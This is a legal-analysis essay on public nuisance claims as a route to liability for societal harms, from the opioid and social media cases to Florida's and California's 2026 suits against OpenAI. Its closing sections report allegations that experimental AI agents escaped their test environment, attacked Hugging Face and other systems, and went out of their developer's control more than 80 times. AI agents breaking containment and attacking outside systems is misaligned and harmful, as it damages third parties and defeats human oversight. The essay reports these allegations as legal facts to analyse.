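# Public nuisance law as a route to liability for societal harms from AI

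## What public nuisance is, and how the opioid cases revived it

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public holds. It is a wrong under the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges built up case by case. In the oldest and clearest example, someone blocks a highway that everyone has a right to use, and the government asks a court to make them clear it. In recent decades US states and cities have sued companies for public nuisance, first over tobacco, guns and lead paint, then over opioid painkillers and social media. In 2026 Florida and California brought public nuisance claims against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The opioid suits matter most for the state of the law because several went through trial and appeal, and the courts disagreed about most of what the claim requires.

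### The tort and its remedy

Public nuisance started in twelfth-century England as a criminal writ against people who encroached on royal land or blocked roads and rivers. It later expanded to cover many unrelated problems. The later examples the Oklahoma Supreme Court gives in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) include ponds that breed malarial mosquitoes, explosives in the middle of a city, brothels and smoke.

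American courts mostly take their definition of public nuisance from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 821B, from 1979, defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the ..." An interference can be unreasonable because it significantly harms public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, or because a statute or regulation forbids the conduct. It can also be unreasonable if the conduct continues or has a lasting effect, and the person responsible knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

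A public right belongs to the community as a whole, like the right to use a road. The right not to be poisoned is a private right belonging to each person, so on the traditional view even a million poisonings are not a public nuisance. The plaintiff must also connect the defendant to the harm. In West Virginia, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough in the chain of events for the law to attach responsibility, and that some remedy will abate the nuisance. Some courts also require that the defendant had control over the thing causing the harm at the time it caused it.

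Governments usually bring public nuisance suits. Leslie Kendrick explains in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023) that state officials sue *parens patriae*, "as parent of the nation," on behalf of everyone in the jurisdiction. To sue, a private person must normally show a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from the public's.

The remedy particular to nuisance is abatement, an order to stop the harmful condition or pay to clean it up. Damages compensate a plaintiff for a past loss. If a factory pollutes a river, abatement would require it to clean the river, while damages would compensate a fisherman for lost income. Abatement is equitable relief, which a judge can usually grant without a jury, and it can cover future work. It is harder to distinguish from damages when it consists of paying for people's treatment over many years.

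### Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson

The modern suits were modeled on the tobacco litigation of the 1990s, which ended in settlements worth $246 billion with all fifty states. Kendrick reports that more than 3,000 opioid suits followed the same pattern, and that Oklahoma's was the first in the country to reach trial.

The state sued three groups of manufacturers on June 30, 2017. Purdue Pharma settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. That left Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Janssen sold a fentanyl patch and several opioid tablets. The state eventually dropped every claim against the company except public nuisance.

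The state's theory was that the company's marketing had overstated the benefits of opioids, played down their dangers, promoted the idea that doctors were undertreating pain, and failed to disclose how little evidence supported long-term use. The trial judge found that the company had described patients who kept asking for higher doses, or came back early for a refill, as having "pseudoaddiction," which it said was really undertreated pain that doctors should address by prescribing more opioids.

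Judge Thad Balkman heard the case without a jury over 33 days in 2019 and held the company liable. He first ordered it to pay $572 million, then cut the sum to $465 million to correct a calculation error, as the law blog Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court sets aside 465 million public nuisance opioid verdict* (2021) recounts. The money would have funded one year of an abatement plan, spread over 21 government programs. Balkman did not scale the award to the company's 3 percent share of the state's opioid prescriptions, and he gave no credit for what Purdue and Teva had paid. The state cross-appealed, seeking funding for twenty years of the plan, about $9.3 billion.

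On November 9, 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed by five votes to one. Oklahoma's 1910 code had adopted the common law of nuisance in words broad enough to cover any unlawful act that endangers the health or safety of others. But Justice Winchester wrote for the majority that the court had, for a century, applied those words only to crimes and property-related harms, such as a leaking oil pipeline, quarry dust, hedges that had grown over a street, and forty cats in one house. The court had never applied them to the sale of a lawful product, and the majority gave several reasons for not doing so.

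One of the majority's reasons was that the state had shown no violation of a public right. The majority confined public rights to indivisible resources such as air, water and public roads. People buy and use products individually, so a product that harms many people violates many private rights rather than a public one. The state had framed its claim as an interference with public health, but the court's earlier public health cases involved diseased animals, sewage and polluted drinking water, which have no benefit, while opioids treat pain. The majority also borrowed a warning from the Illinois Supreme Court, which had rejected Chicago's nuisance suit against gun makers in 2004. If the public has a right to be free of the risk that others will misuse a lawful product, then drunk driving would support nuisance claims against brewers, liquor stores and bars. The contrast with sewage is less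 convincing than this warning, because the state objected to deceptive marketing, which has no medical use.

The majority next found that Johnson & Johnson did not control its opioids after selling them. The company sold to wholesalers, who supplied pharmacies and hospitals, and doctors decided which patients got the drugs. It controlled none of those steps, the laws that regulated them, or what patients did with the pills. The majority reasoned that without control, the company could not abate the alleged nuisance. It had stopped promoting opioids years before, and paying for the state's programs would not end addiction. The majority combined this with a separate objection, that Balkman had held the company responsible for the other 97 percent of opioids on the Oklahoma market. That objection concerns the size of the award. A court could address it by apportioning the cost, but would still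 have to decide whether a seller must control its product after the sale to be liable under nuisance law.

The majority also feared that nuisance liability would have no limits. Ordinary negligence and product claims in Oklahoma expire after two years, but a nuisance lasts as long as the harmful condition does, and some of the products in the case had gone on sale more than twenty years earlier. The majority wondered whether sugar producers and fast-food chains would also be liable for obesity, and carmakers for lung disease.

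Finally, the state's complaint already fell under product liability, the law that makes sellers answer to injured people for defective products or missing warnings, because it centered on a failure to warn. The American Law Institute had taken the same position in 2020, when its Restatement (Third) called public nuisance an "inapt vehicle" for mass harms from products. These objections rested on the majority's view that opioid addiction was a policy problem and that a judge who divided money among 21 programs was doing the legislature's job.

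Justice Edmondson dissented, although he too would have reversed Balkman's judgment. He wanted a jury to decide whether the company's own false statements to Oklahoma doctors had helped to create a nuisance, and what damage those statements had caused. That would have resolved the 97 percent problem. He relied on old cases to answer the other objections. A wagon left standing in a street can be a public nuisance, though it has nothing to do with the owner's land. A New York court held in 1908 that fireworks in a crowded city can be one too, and the injured bystander could recover even though nothing is left to abate once a firework has exploded.

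The dissenting justice's best argument concerned the overlap with product liability. He pointed out that the same conduct can support both a nuisance claim and a product liability claim, and that the majority never said Oklahoma's attorney general could bring the latter. A patient can sue over their own injury, but the public cost of an addiction crisis is a separate loss. The majority directed the state to product liability law, which may not give it a remedy for that loss.

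### Ohio and West Virginia

Two Ohio counties, Trumbull and Lake, got further than Oklahoma before they lost. They persuaded a jury that the pharmacy chains Walgreens, CVS and Walmart had contributed to the epidemic by filling prescriptions without controls to stop illicit ones, and a federal judge ordered the chains to pay $650 million in abatement. The federal appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of Ohio whether state law allowed such a claim, and the court held in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024) that it did not.

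The decision rested almost entirely on the Ohio Product Liability Act, not on public rights or control. In 2002 the same court had let Cincinnati bring a nuisance suit against gun makers. The legislature responded by amending the act, first to abolish all common-law product liability claims, and then to provide that this category "also includes" any public nuisance claim over the design, marketing or sale of a product. The counties argued that the act covered only claims for compensatory damages, whereas they wanted abatement. The majority held that the kind of relief made no difference.

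Justice Stewart, joined by one colleague, would have allowed suits for abatement. She wrote that Ohio counties had spent abatement money on treatment centers, drug courts and needle exchanges, and that no one would argue those programs compensated the counties for anything. The majority disagreed, and on January 31, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit issued an order in *Trumbull Cnty., Ohio v. Purdue Pharma, L.P.* vacating the $650 million award.

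West Virginia has no comparable statute. The city of Huntington and Cabell County, where more than one resident in ten was or had been addicted to opioids by 2017, sued the country's three largest drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson. Their case was a bellwether, a test case tried early to guide the settlement of many similar lawsuits. Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses without a jury in 2021 and ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that state nuisance law did not cover the sale of drugs and that, even if it did, the plaintiffs had not proved their case. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court for guidance, but that court declined to give it. The Fourth Circuit therefore predicted what the state court would hold, and vacated Faber's judgment on October 28, 2025.

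The judges disagreed with the Oklahoma court on nearly every issue that both courts addressed. They reasoned that West Virginia courts had always defined public nuisance broadly and had never excluded products. They also said that product liability compensates individuals for their own injuries, while a nuisance suit serves the whole community, including people who never used the product but live with its effects. The Oklahoma decision interpreted another state's statute and was not binding in West Virginia.

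The Fourth Circuit did not list control among the elements, but it addressed the same concern as a question of causation. Faber had reasoned that doctors who overprescribed, pharmacists who filled the prescriptions and people who diverted the pills all broke the causal chain between the distributors and the harm. The Fourth Circuit replied that later acts by others do not excuse a negligent defendant who could reasonably have foreseen them.

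An important difference from the Oklahoma case was how much control the defendants had over the drugs. The federal Controlled Substances Act requires distributors to look out for "suspicious" orders, such as unusually large ones, and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Faber had read that duty as little more than a ban on supplying pharmacies that worked as fronts for the illicit market. The Fourth Circuit held that it applied to every order, and pointed to evidence that the distributors kept raising the limits that would have triggered a review. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders from a single Cabell County pharmacy as over the limit and reported 16. A company with a legal duty to examine each order and hold back the doubtful ones has something close to control over the drugs, at least until they ship, which is more than Johnson & Johnson had when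 it sold to wholesalers.

As a remedy, the plaintiffs had asked for $2.5 billion to fund fifteen years of prevention, treatment and recovery programs. The judges held that abatement can include money for repairing the harm, since widespread harm to the public can hardly be abated without spending money. They left it to Faber to strike out any part of the plan that would not repair the harm.

In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again, holding that the city and county had not proved a public nuisance (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*). The appeals court's reading of West Virginia law still stands, because a trial judge cannot overturn it, but it is a federal prediction that the state's own judges could contradict. After nine years, the city and county have won nothing from the case. Other plaintiffs in the state did better.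 By 2023 the more than 80 opioid suits that West Virginia and its cities, counties and hospitals had brought in state court were over, most of them through settlements.

### Merrill against Kendrick

Public nuisance claims often lose in court yet still lead to billions of dollars in payments, which raises the suspicion that something other than law is driving the results. Thomas Merrill, a law professor at Columbia, makes that charge. Kendrick, who teaches at the University of Virginia, admits that public nuisance lets executive officials use the courts on problems that belong to legislatures and regulators, but defends it as a response to regulators who underperform, companies that deceive or disobey them, and ordinary tort law that leaves the resulting harm without redress. Merrill (2023), in *The New Public Nuisance*, restates this defense as the claim that nuisance suits are a "second-best"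 remedy, and disputes its premises.

Kendrick's argument depends on public nuisance being real law, with duties that a company can know about. She argues that it has long dealt with harmful products and that it resembles a familiar tort duty, under which people who create a risk, even innocently, must protect others from it. For example, a driver whose truck breaks down on the highway has to warn traffic. Merrill answers that every driver knows that rule and courts settled it long ago, whereas nobody can tell in advance what counts as "unreasonable interference" with a public right. He calls the definition a Rorschach blot and asks whether phone makers commit a nuisance because people text while driving. The breadth is also fairly new. William Prosser, who drafted the section for the American Law Institute, had written "criminal interference." After the members rejected that wording, Prosser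 resigned, and his successor replaced "criminal" with "unreasonable."

This objection is strongest when the plaintiff cannot name a law that the defendant broke, so it is much weaker in Huntington, where Congress and a federal agency had established the duty in question.

The related charge about democracy concerns who decides what the public interest is. Merrill thinks only elected bodies, or agencies to which they have delegated the job, may decide this. A legislature could declare the sale of opioids a public nuisance, but he thinks that no reasonable one would, and that a court should not do it in the legislature's place.

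Merrill mostly grants the premise that regulation failed for opioids, and blames the Food and Drug Administration, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the state authorities that license doctors. But he thinks the failure could be repaired by ordinary means, since by 2023 everyone wanted the problem fixed and agencies had begun to correct themselves. All fifty state attorneys general sued over opioids, which Kendrick finds striking in such divided times and Merrill puts down to fear of missing a bonanza. He accepts that guns and climate change are different, because politics really is deadlocked on those issues. That concession only partly helps Kendrick's argument, because deadlock usually means that voters disagree, and a court that steps in is then deciding a live political dispute.

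The last premise is that the suits do some good. Merrill traces their defects to money. Once states began to seek large sums instead of orders to stop, they could hire private firms on contingency fees, which come out of whatever the suit wins. Those firms look for defendants who can pay. Smugglers and the doctors who ran pill mills mostly escape, the agencies at fault are immune, and drug companies may stop making painkillers that cancer patients need. Attorneys general, meanwhile, gain a source of revenue and a campaign issue. Kendrick counts such distortions among the perils of public nuisance and weighs them against the perils of doing without it. Neither side has much evidence about which are greater. The Ohio treatment centers suggest that the money can reach the people it is meant for, but this does not address Merrill's point about who pays.

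### State bills to curb the suits

Some legislatures have begun to bar public nuisance claims over products. In 2025 Montana enacted H.B. 791, which excludes from public nuisance any claim over the design, manufacture, distribution, sale or marketing of products. The law firm Dechert's *States Consider Options To Curtail Public Nuisance Suits* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind, though Ohio's amended product liability act had much the same effect years earlier.

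Indiana's House Bill 1417 would allow only the state and its agencies to bring public nuisance suits, shutting out cities, school districts and private individuals. A state senate committee had already narrowed the bill when Dechert described it as still under consideration on May 4, 2026. An attorney general could still sue under Indiana's bill, but in Montana that would depend on whether the thing that caused the harm counts as a product.

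## The social media cases: school districts and New Mexico v. Meta

The social media suits avoid one problem that defeated Oklahoma's suit against Johnson & Johnson. The company gave up control of its pills when it sold them, but a social media company runs its platform every day and can change it at any time. The suits are still difficult because teenage depression has many causes, several companies compete for teenagers' attention, and federal law protects much of what a platform does. A Kentucky school district overcame these difficulties well enough to get a trial, and New Mexico won a judgment.

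### The school districts and the Breathitt case

School districts from several states have sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the companies behind TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. They allege that the companies targeted schools and designed their platforms to make children use them compulsively, and that schools had to spend money and staff time dealing with the resulting harm to students' mental health and behavior. Their cases are before one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California, as part of a multidistrict litigation, a procedure for handling similar federal suits together.

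One of the districts, Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, sued for negligence and public nuisance. It had spent $62,330 on phone holders, monitoring software and educational programs, and lost $2,183 to property damage connected with a TikTok challenge. Most of its claim was for the time of teachers and other staff, which it valued at $2.2 million to $3 million over several years.

The companies moved for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on February 9, 2026, and gave her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

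The main legal obstacle was Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content supplied by others. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier ruled that the districts could sue over features that do not depend on content, such as weak age checks, poor parental controls and barriers to deleting an account. She excluded claims over endless feeds, engagement algorithms, the timing of notifications and the lack of default time limits, because Section 230 or the First Amendment barred them. Those exclusions covered the features most obviously designed to keep children scrolling. The district could still argue that the companies should have warned of risks they knew about, because that duty comes from a company's own knowledge, not its role as a publisher.

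Breathitt therefore had to connect the remaining defects to its costs. Kentucky law asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which need not be the only factor or the main one. The district's evidence about design came from company records, which showed, for example, that only 0.38 percent of young people's Instagram accounts used parental controls. The district blamed this on the way Meta had built the controls. Its evidence about the effects was local, including a 2021 survey in which 19.2 percent of Breathitt's sixth graders, most of them too young to have accounts, reported checking social media every couple of minutes. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could infer that proper age checks would have kept those children off the platforms.

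She also found enough evidence that the companies could have foreseen harm to schools in particular. In 2015 a Meta employee wrote that the company needed to optimize for students sneaking a look at their phones under the desk in chemistry class.

The district's case was weak on measurement. Its estimates of lost time covered social media as a whole and did not separate disruption caused by poor parental controls from disruption caused by algorithms it could not sue over. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Kentucky law did not require the district to separate them, and that a jury could divide the blame among the companies. She decided only that the evidence justified a trial, and a jury might have found the causal link too weak.

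The district did less well on abatement. It wanted the companies to fund a 15-year plan, mostly mental health services for students. It intended to ask the jury for the cost as damages, then ask the judge to order the companies to fund whatever the jury's award left out. Gonzalez Rogers did not allow this, because a federal court cannot grant equitable relief when damages would provide the same remedy, and the district could not explain how the two requests differed. She left open the possibility of an injunction requiring the companies to change their conduct. She did not decide whether the district had shown interference with a public right, which the companies had not made a ground of their motion.

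Breathitt's case settled in May 2026, before a jury could decide the questions the judge had left to it. Her rulings on Section 230 also apply to the other districts' suits. In late August, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube were still defending claims in many courts over harm to children, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

### New Mexico's case and the polluting factory

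New Mexico sued Meta alone, in December 2023, and Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid split the case into two phases. In the first, a jury considered claims under the Unfair Practices Act, the state's consumer protection law. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. In May Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury, and on August 6 he ruled for the state (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

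He found that New Mexico had a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause." Major depressive episodes among the state's young people had more than doubled in about a decade. Some of the most damaging evidence of sexual exploitation came from Meta's own files. In a 2019 document, its staff reported that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers," adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, were teenagers.

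Biedscheid organized his ruling around a comparison from Meta's lawyers. They argued that if a factory pollutes the air, a court may order it to stop the emissions and cure the existing harm, but may not close the factory, obstruct its production or charge the owner for illnesses that the emissions did not cause. Biedscheid agreed, and treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

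The comparison helped the state on the question of a public right. Meta argued that its services were private and that the state was describing many individual injuries. Biedscheid answered that the harm spreads into schools, hospitals and police work, which the whole public shares. He relied on a Restatement example in which a polluter who deprives a hundred landowners of clean water has not created a public nuisance for that reason alone, but one who kills the fish in a river where everyone may fish has. School staff had testified that Instagram disrupted their classes, and a psychiatrist had described children sleeping in emergency room hallways until a psychiatric bed opened.

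This reasoning has no obvious limit. Alcohol also burdens hospitals and police, and the Oklahoma court had warned of nuisance suits against brewers. But Biedscheid had another ground that does not depend on shared resources. New Mexico's statute covers anything that injures public health, safety, morals or welfare, or that interferes with public rights. In 1940 the state's supreme court reasoned that an unqualified person who practiced medicine could be a public nuisance because he endangered the health of a whole community. Oklahoma's supreme court read that state's broad statute narrowly, but New Mexico's appeals courts would have to explain away the 1940 case to do the same.

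Biedscheid also used the jury's verdict as evidence that Meta had acted unreasonably, although he thought the state had proved this in other ways too. The verdict partly answers Merrill's complaint that nobody can know in advance what counts as unreasonable, since Meta knew that it must not mislead consumers. It answers the complaint less well for the design of the platforms, because the jury had considered what Meta told the public and what it left out.

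### One company and many causes

Meta pointed out that many things harm teenagers' mental health, and that teenagers spend more time on other companies' platforms. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. The state's own representative named Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's intimate images.

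Under New Mexico law, a cause of harm need not be the only one if it is a significant link in producing the harm. Biedscheid also followed a 2017 California decision on lead paint, *People v. ConAgra*, in which the court held that a manufacturer was not excused because other manufacturers had contributed to the harm. The main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who estimated that 21 percent of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid thought the experts had considered too little of the evidence.

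Ward's estimate, even if right, covers all social media rather than Meta alone. The case against Meta in particular rested on other expert opinion, Meta's internal documents, and school staff who named Instagram as their largest source of trouble. This evidence supports the finding that Meta contributed to the crisis but does not show how much.

Biedscheid dealt with poverty, violence and other causes outside social media by borrowing a rule from personal injury law, under which someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury. The rule makes Meta responsible for the extra harm it does to vulnerable children, but not for depression they would have had anyway. Clinics that draw on an abatement fund cannot easily tell which patients would have been depressed anyway.

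### How the judge calculated the fund

The state had asked for $3.7 billion. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. The fund allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening, $33 million to awareness and prevention, $15 million to referrals and coordination, and $9 million to running and evaluating the programs.

The judge started from the state's cost estimate for a 15-year plan and cut the period to five years, because a longer plan would treat harms that do not yet exist. He excluded the cost of new hospitals and clinics. He also reduced most of the cost categories to reflect Meta's market share, since other social media companies shared responsibility.

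This last reduction avoids a fault in the Oklahoma award, which took no account of market share. But Biedscheid gave no figure for Meta's share and did not specify whether he meant its share of users, time or revenue. If the state's costs were the same each year, five years of them would come to about $1.2 billion. His other cuts removed a little more than half of that, but readers cannot tell from the judgment how much of that reduction reflects market share. Market share is also a rough measure of responsibility, because by Biedscheid's account Instagram caused more trouble in schools than platforms that teenagers used more.

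### Which design changes he ordered

Biedscheid rejected Section 230 as a defense to liability because the state was suing over the platforms' design, not users' posts. He found no binding decision on the point and followed decisions by courts elsewhere. In one of them, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat "Speed Filter" that allegedly encouraged dangerous behavior.

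His orders apply to Facebook and Instagram accounts in New Mexico for five years. Users under 18 may spend no more than 90 hours a month on the two platforms combined. Meta must stop most push notifications to them overnight and during school hours, and hide the number of "likes" on posts unless a parent agrees to show it. Meta may not recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected to, or let those adults message them. A person must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.

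The judgment also requires Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its AI chatbots, and to prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor. Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet claimed to be surprised that they did not use its chatbots as instructed. He held that malicious and mischievous use was to be expected. He did not separately discuss whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes.

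The state did not get everything it wanted. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorney general had asked for the removal of infinite scroll and autoplay. Biedscheid refused, and also declined to order any change to Meta's algorithms. These features determine how users see other people's posts, so orders about them might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. The whole industry uses them, and he thought restricting one company could damage it unfairly. He also declined to require stricter age checks for younger children, partly because the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 limits the collection of data from children under 13.

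Both Gonzalez Rogers and Biedscheid separated design from content, but they drew the line in different places.

| Feature | Could the school districts sue over it? | Did New Mexico get a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Yes | Yes, within the limits of federal privacy law |
| Poor parental controls | Yes | Yes, parents must approve changes to default safety settings |
| No default limits on time | No | Yes, a 90-hour monthly cap |
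| Timing of notifications | No | Yes, quiet hours overnight and during school |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | No | Yes, a ban |
| Endless feeds | No | No |
| Engagement algorithms | No | No |

If an appeals court preferred Gonzalez Rogers's line, Meta could challenge the time cap, the quiet hours and the ban on recommendations. It could also challenge part of the liability finding, because Biedscheid counted infinite scroll and algorithms among the features that harm teenagers even though he would not order Meta to change them. Meta has to pay for treatment and issue warnings, but it can keep much of what he found harmful in operation.

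Those refusals also bear on the objection that a trial judge was regulating an industry. Biedscheid wrote that rules for features used across the industry should come from legislatures or the executive. He rejected the state's request for an outside monitor, who would have set standards as well as checked compliance, and he took many of his measures on compulsive use from Meta's proposals. But his limit of 90 hours a month for teenagers looks like something a legislature would enact, and he did not explain how he chose the number. He refused stricter age checks partly because, he said, users would move to rival platforms. The cap, about three hours a day, could have the same effect.

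### The appeal and the settlement with the states

Meta said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period for its obligations pauses during the appeal. The penalty and the fund total $942 million, compared with Meta's profit of about $60 billion in 2025.

Later that month Meta settled with 47 other states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico and Florida did not join. The deal interrupted a federal trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, and the judge approved it on August 26 (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years and to make its platforms safer for minors.

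The claims in the Oakland trial concerned state consumer protection laws and the federal children's privacy act, according to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026), so the settlement is not a victory for public nuisance. The terms of the states' release determine whether they also gave up any nuisance claims over the same conduct.

Consumer protection law can produce much larger awards than the New Mexico fund, and it does not require the state to prove interference with a public right or justify a plan of repair. On October 21, 2026, in a separate New Mexico case, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The jury had found 43,899,720 violations, for which the maximum total penalty was $219 billion.

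## The Florida and California suits against OpenAI

Florida had already brought a public nuisance claim against an AI developer when it stayed out of the states' settlement with Meta. On June 1, 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT harms its users and the people some of them attack. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had left the company's test environment and attacked other organizations' computers.

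### Florida's tenth count

Count X, the last in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), alleges public nuisance under two Florida statutes, sections 60.05 and 823.01, and the common law. It defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health." This is broader than the Restatement's definition because it omits the word "unreasonable," though the state also alleges that OpenAI acted unreasonably.

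Florida treats several harms as violations of one public right to health, safety and peace. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm, violence and eating disorders, addicts teenagers, and causes cognitive decline. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes two of the state's examples. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, allegedly used it.

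Count X relies on the wrongdoing by OpenAI alleged in the other nine counts. Those counts allege unfair and deceptive trade practices (including collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent), negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. Each of those wrongs has its own established standard, so Florida can partly answer Merrill's criticism about vagueness. But relying on them also exposes Count X to the Oklahoma court's objection that such a claim belongs under product liability law.

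Florida has made that objection easier by pleading that ChatGPT is a product, defective "when it leaves Defendants' control." The phrase is standard in product claims, but OpenAI could quote it in any court that requires a nuisance defendant to control the source of the harm. It hardly fits ChatGPT, though, because OpenAI operates ChatGPT and can change it at any time. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI would be inconsistent if it also argued that Florida should use product liability law instead of nuisance, because a judge can hardly require that if ChatGPT is not a product.

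Florida seeks an injunction, money, and a declaration that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance. Some of the money would pay for abatement, but Count X also seeks money for "severe economic costs" that the state and its residents have already borne, which looks like damages. Neither the count nor the list of remedies includes a plan for spending an abatement fund, so a judge would have no plan to examine like those in the opioid cases. Civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation would come from the trade practices act and would not depend on the nuisance claim.

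According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), OpenAI responded that it continually updates ChatGPT's training so that the chatbot recognizes acute distress, calms dangerous conversations and directs people to crisis support.

### A public harm or many private injuries

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. Under the Oklahoma court's reasoning, however, self-harm is a private injury no matter how many users suffer it. New Mexico overcame this difficulty with testimony about crowded emergency rooms and disrupted classes. Florida will need similar evidence that the harm has spread from users to services that everyone shares.

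Violence is the most public of the harms in Count X, because the victims of a shooting may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI also has its best causation defense here, since someone else committed the crime. The company argues in the private suits that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument from the opioid distributors where the later acts were foreseeable, but a Florida court does not have to follow that ruling.

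Cognitive decline involves no criminal acting between the company and the user, but a person's loss of critical thinking is a highly private injury with many possible causes. Dependence among teenagers is probably Florida's strongest ground, because it most resembles the harm to children that New Mexico proved against Meta.

Florida law adds two obstacles. Section 60.05 lets the attorney general sue over nuisances defined in section 823.05, which mainly concerns buildings and other places. The common law claim may avoid this limit, but in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit against gun makers, which included a nuisance claim. The trial judge had held that a defendant must control the activity that creates the nuisance, and the appeals court added that judges may not use injunctions to enact regulations. The rule on injunctions is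 the more serious threat to Florida's case, because OpenAI has far more control over ChatGPT than a gun maker has over a gun it has sold.

### Florida's request to stop new models

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that the count about children's data arose under the federal children's privacy act. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida called this argument "preposterous" because the state had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The ruling did not decide the nuisance claim.

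On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the motion added new facts, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and entered outside servers and government websites. No ruling on the motion has been reported as of early December 2026.

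The two halves of the request address different dangers. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would not stop an experimental agent from escaping, and halting new models would do little for a teenager who already depends on an existing one. The second half also requires someone to decide which guardrails are good enough, which is close to what the court in *Penelas* said judges may not do. OpenAI made a similar argument in a Hawaii case, calling the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Scientific American, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

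### California's complaint

Bonta's suit is about the incidents themselves. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

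The state calls the attack foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models it is testing, and that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It lists other targets, including databases of widely used code, informational websites, foreign government databases of health information, and OpenAI's own systems. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear from that figure alone how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the company.

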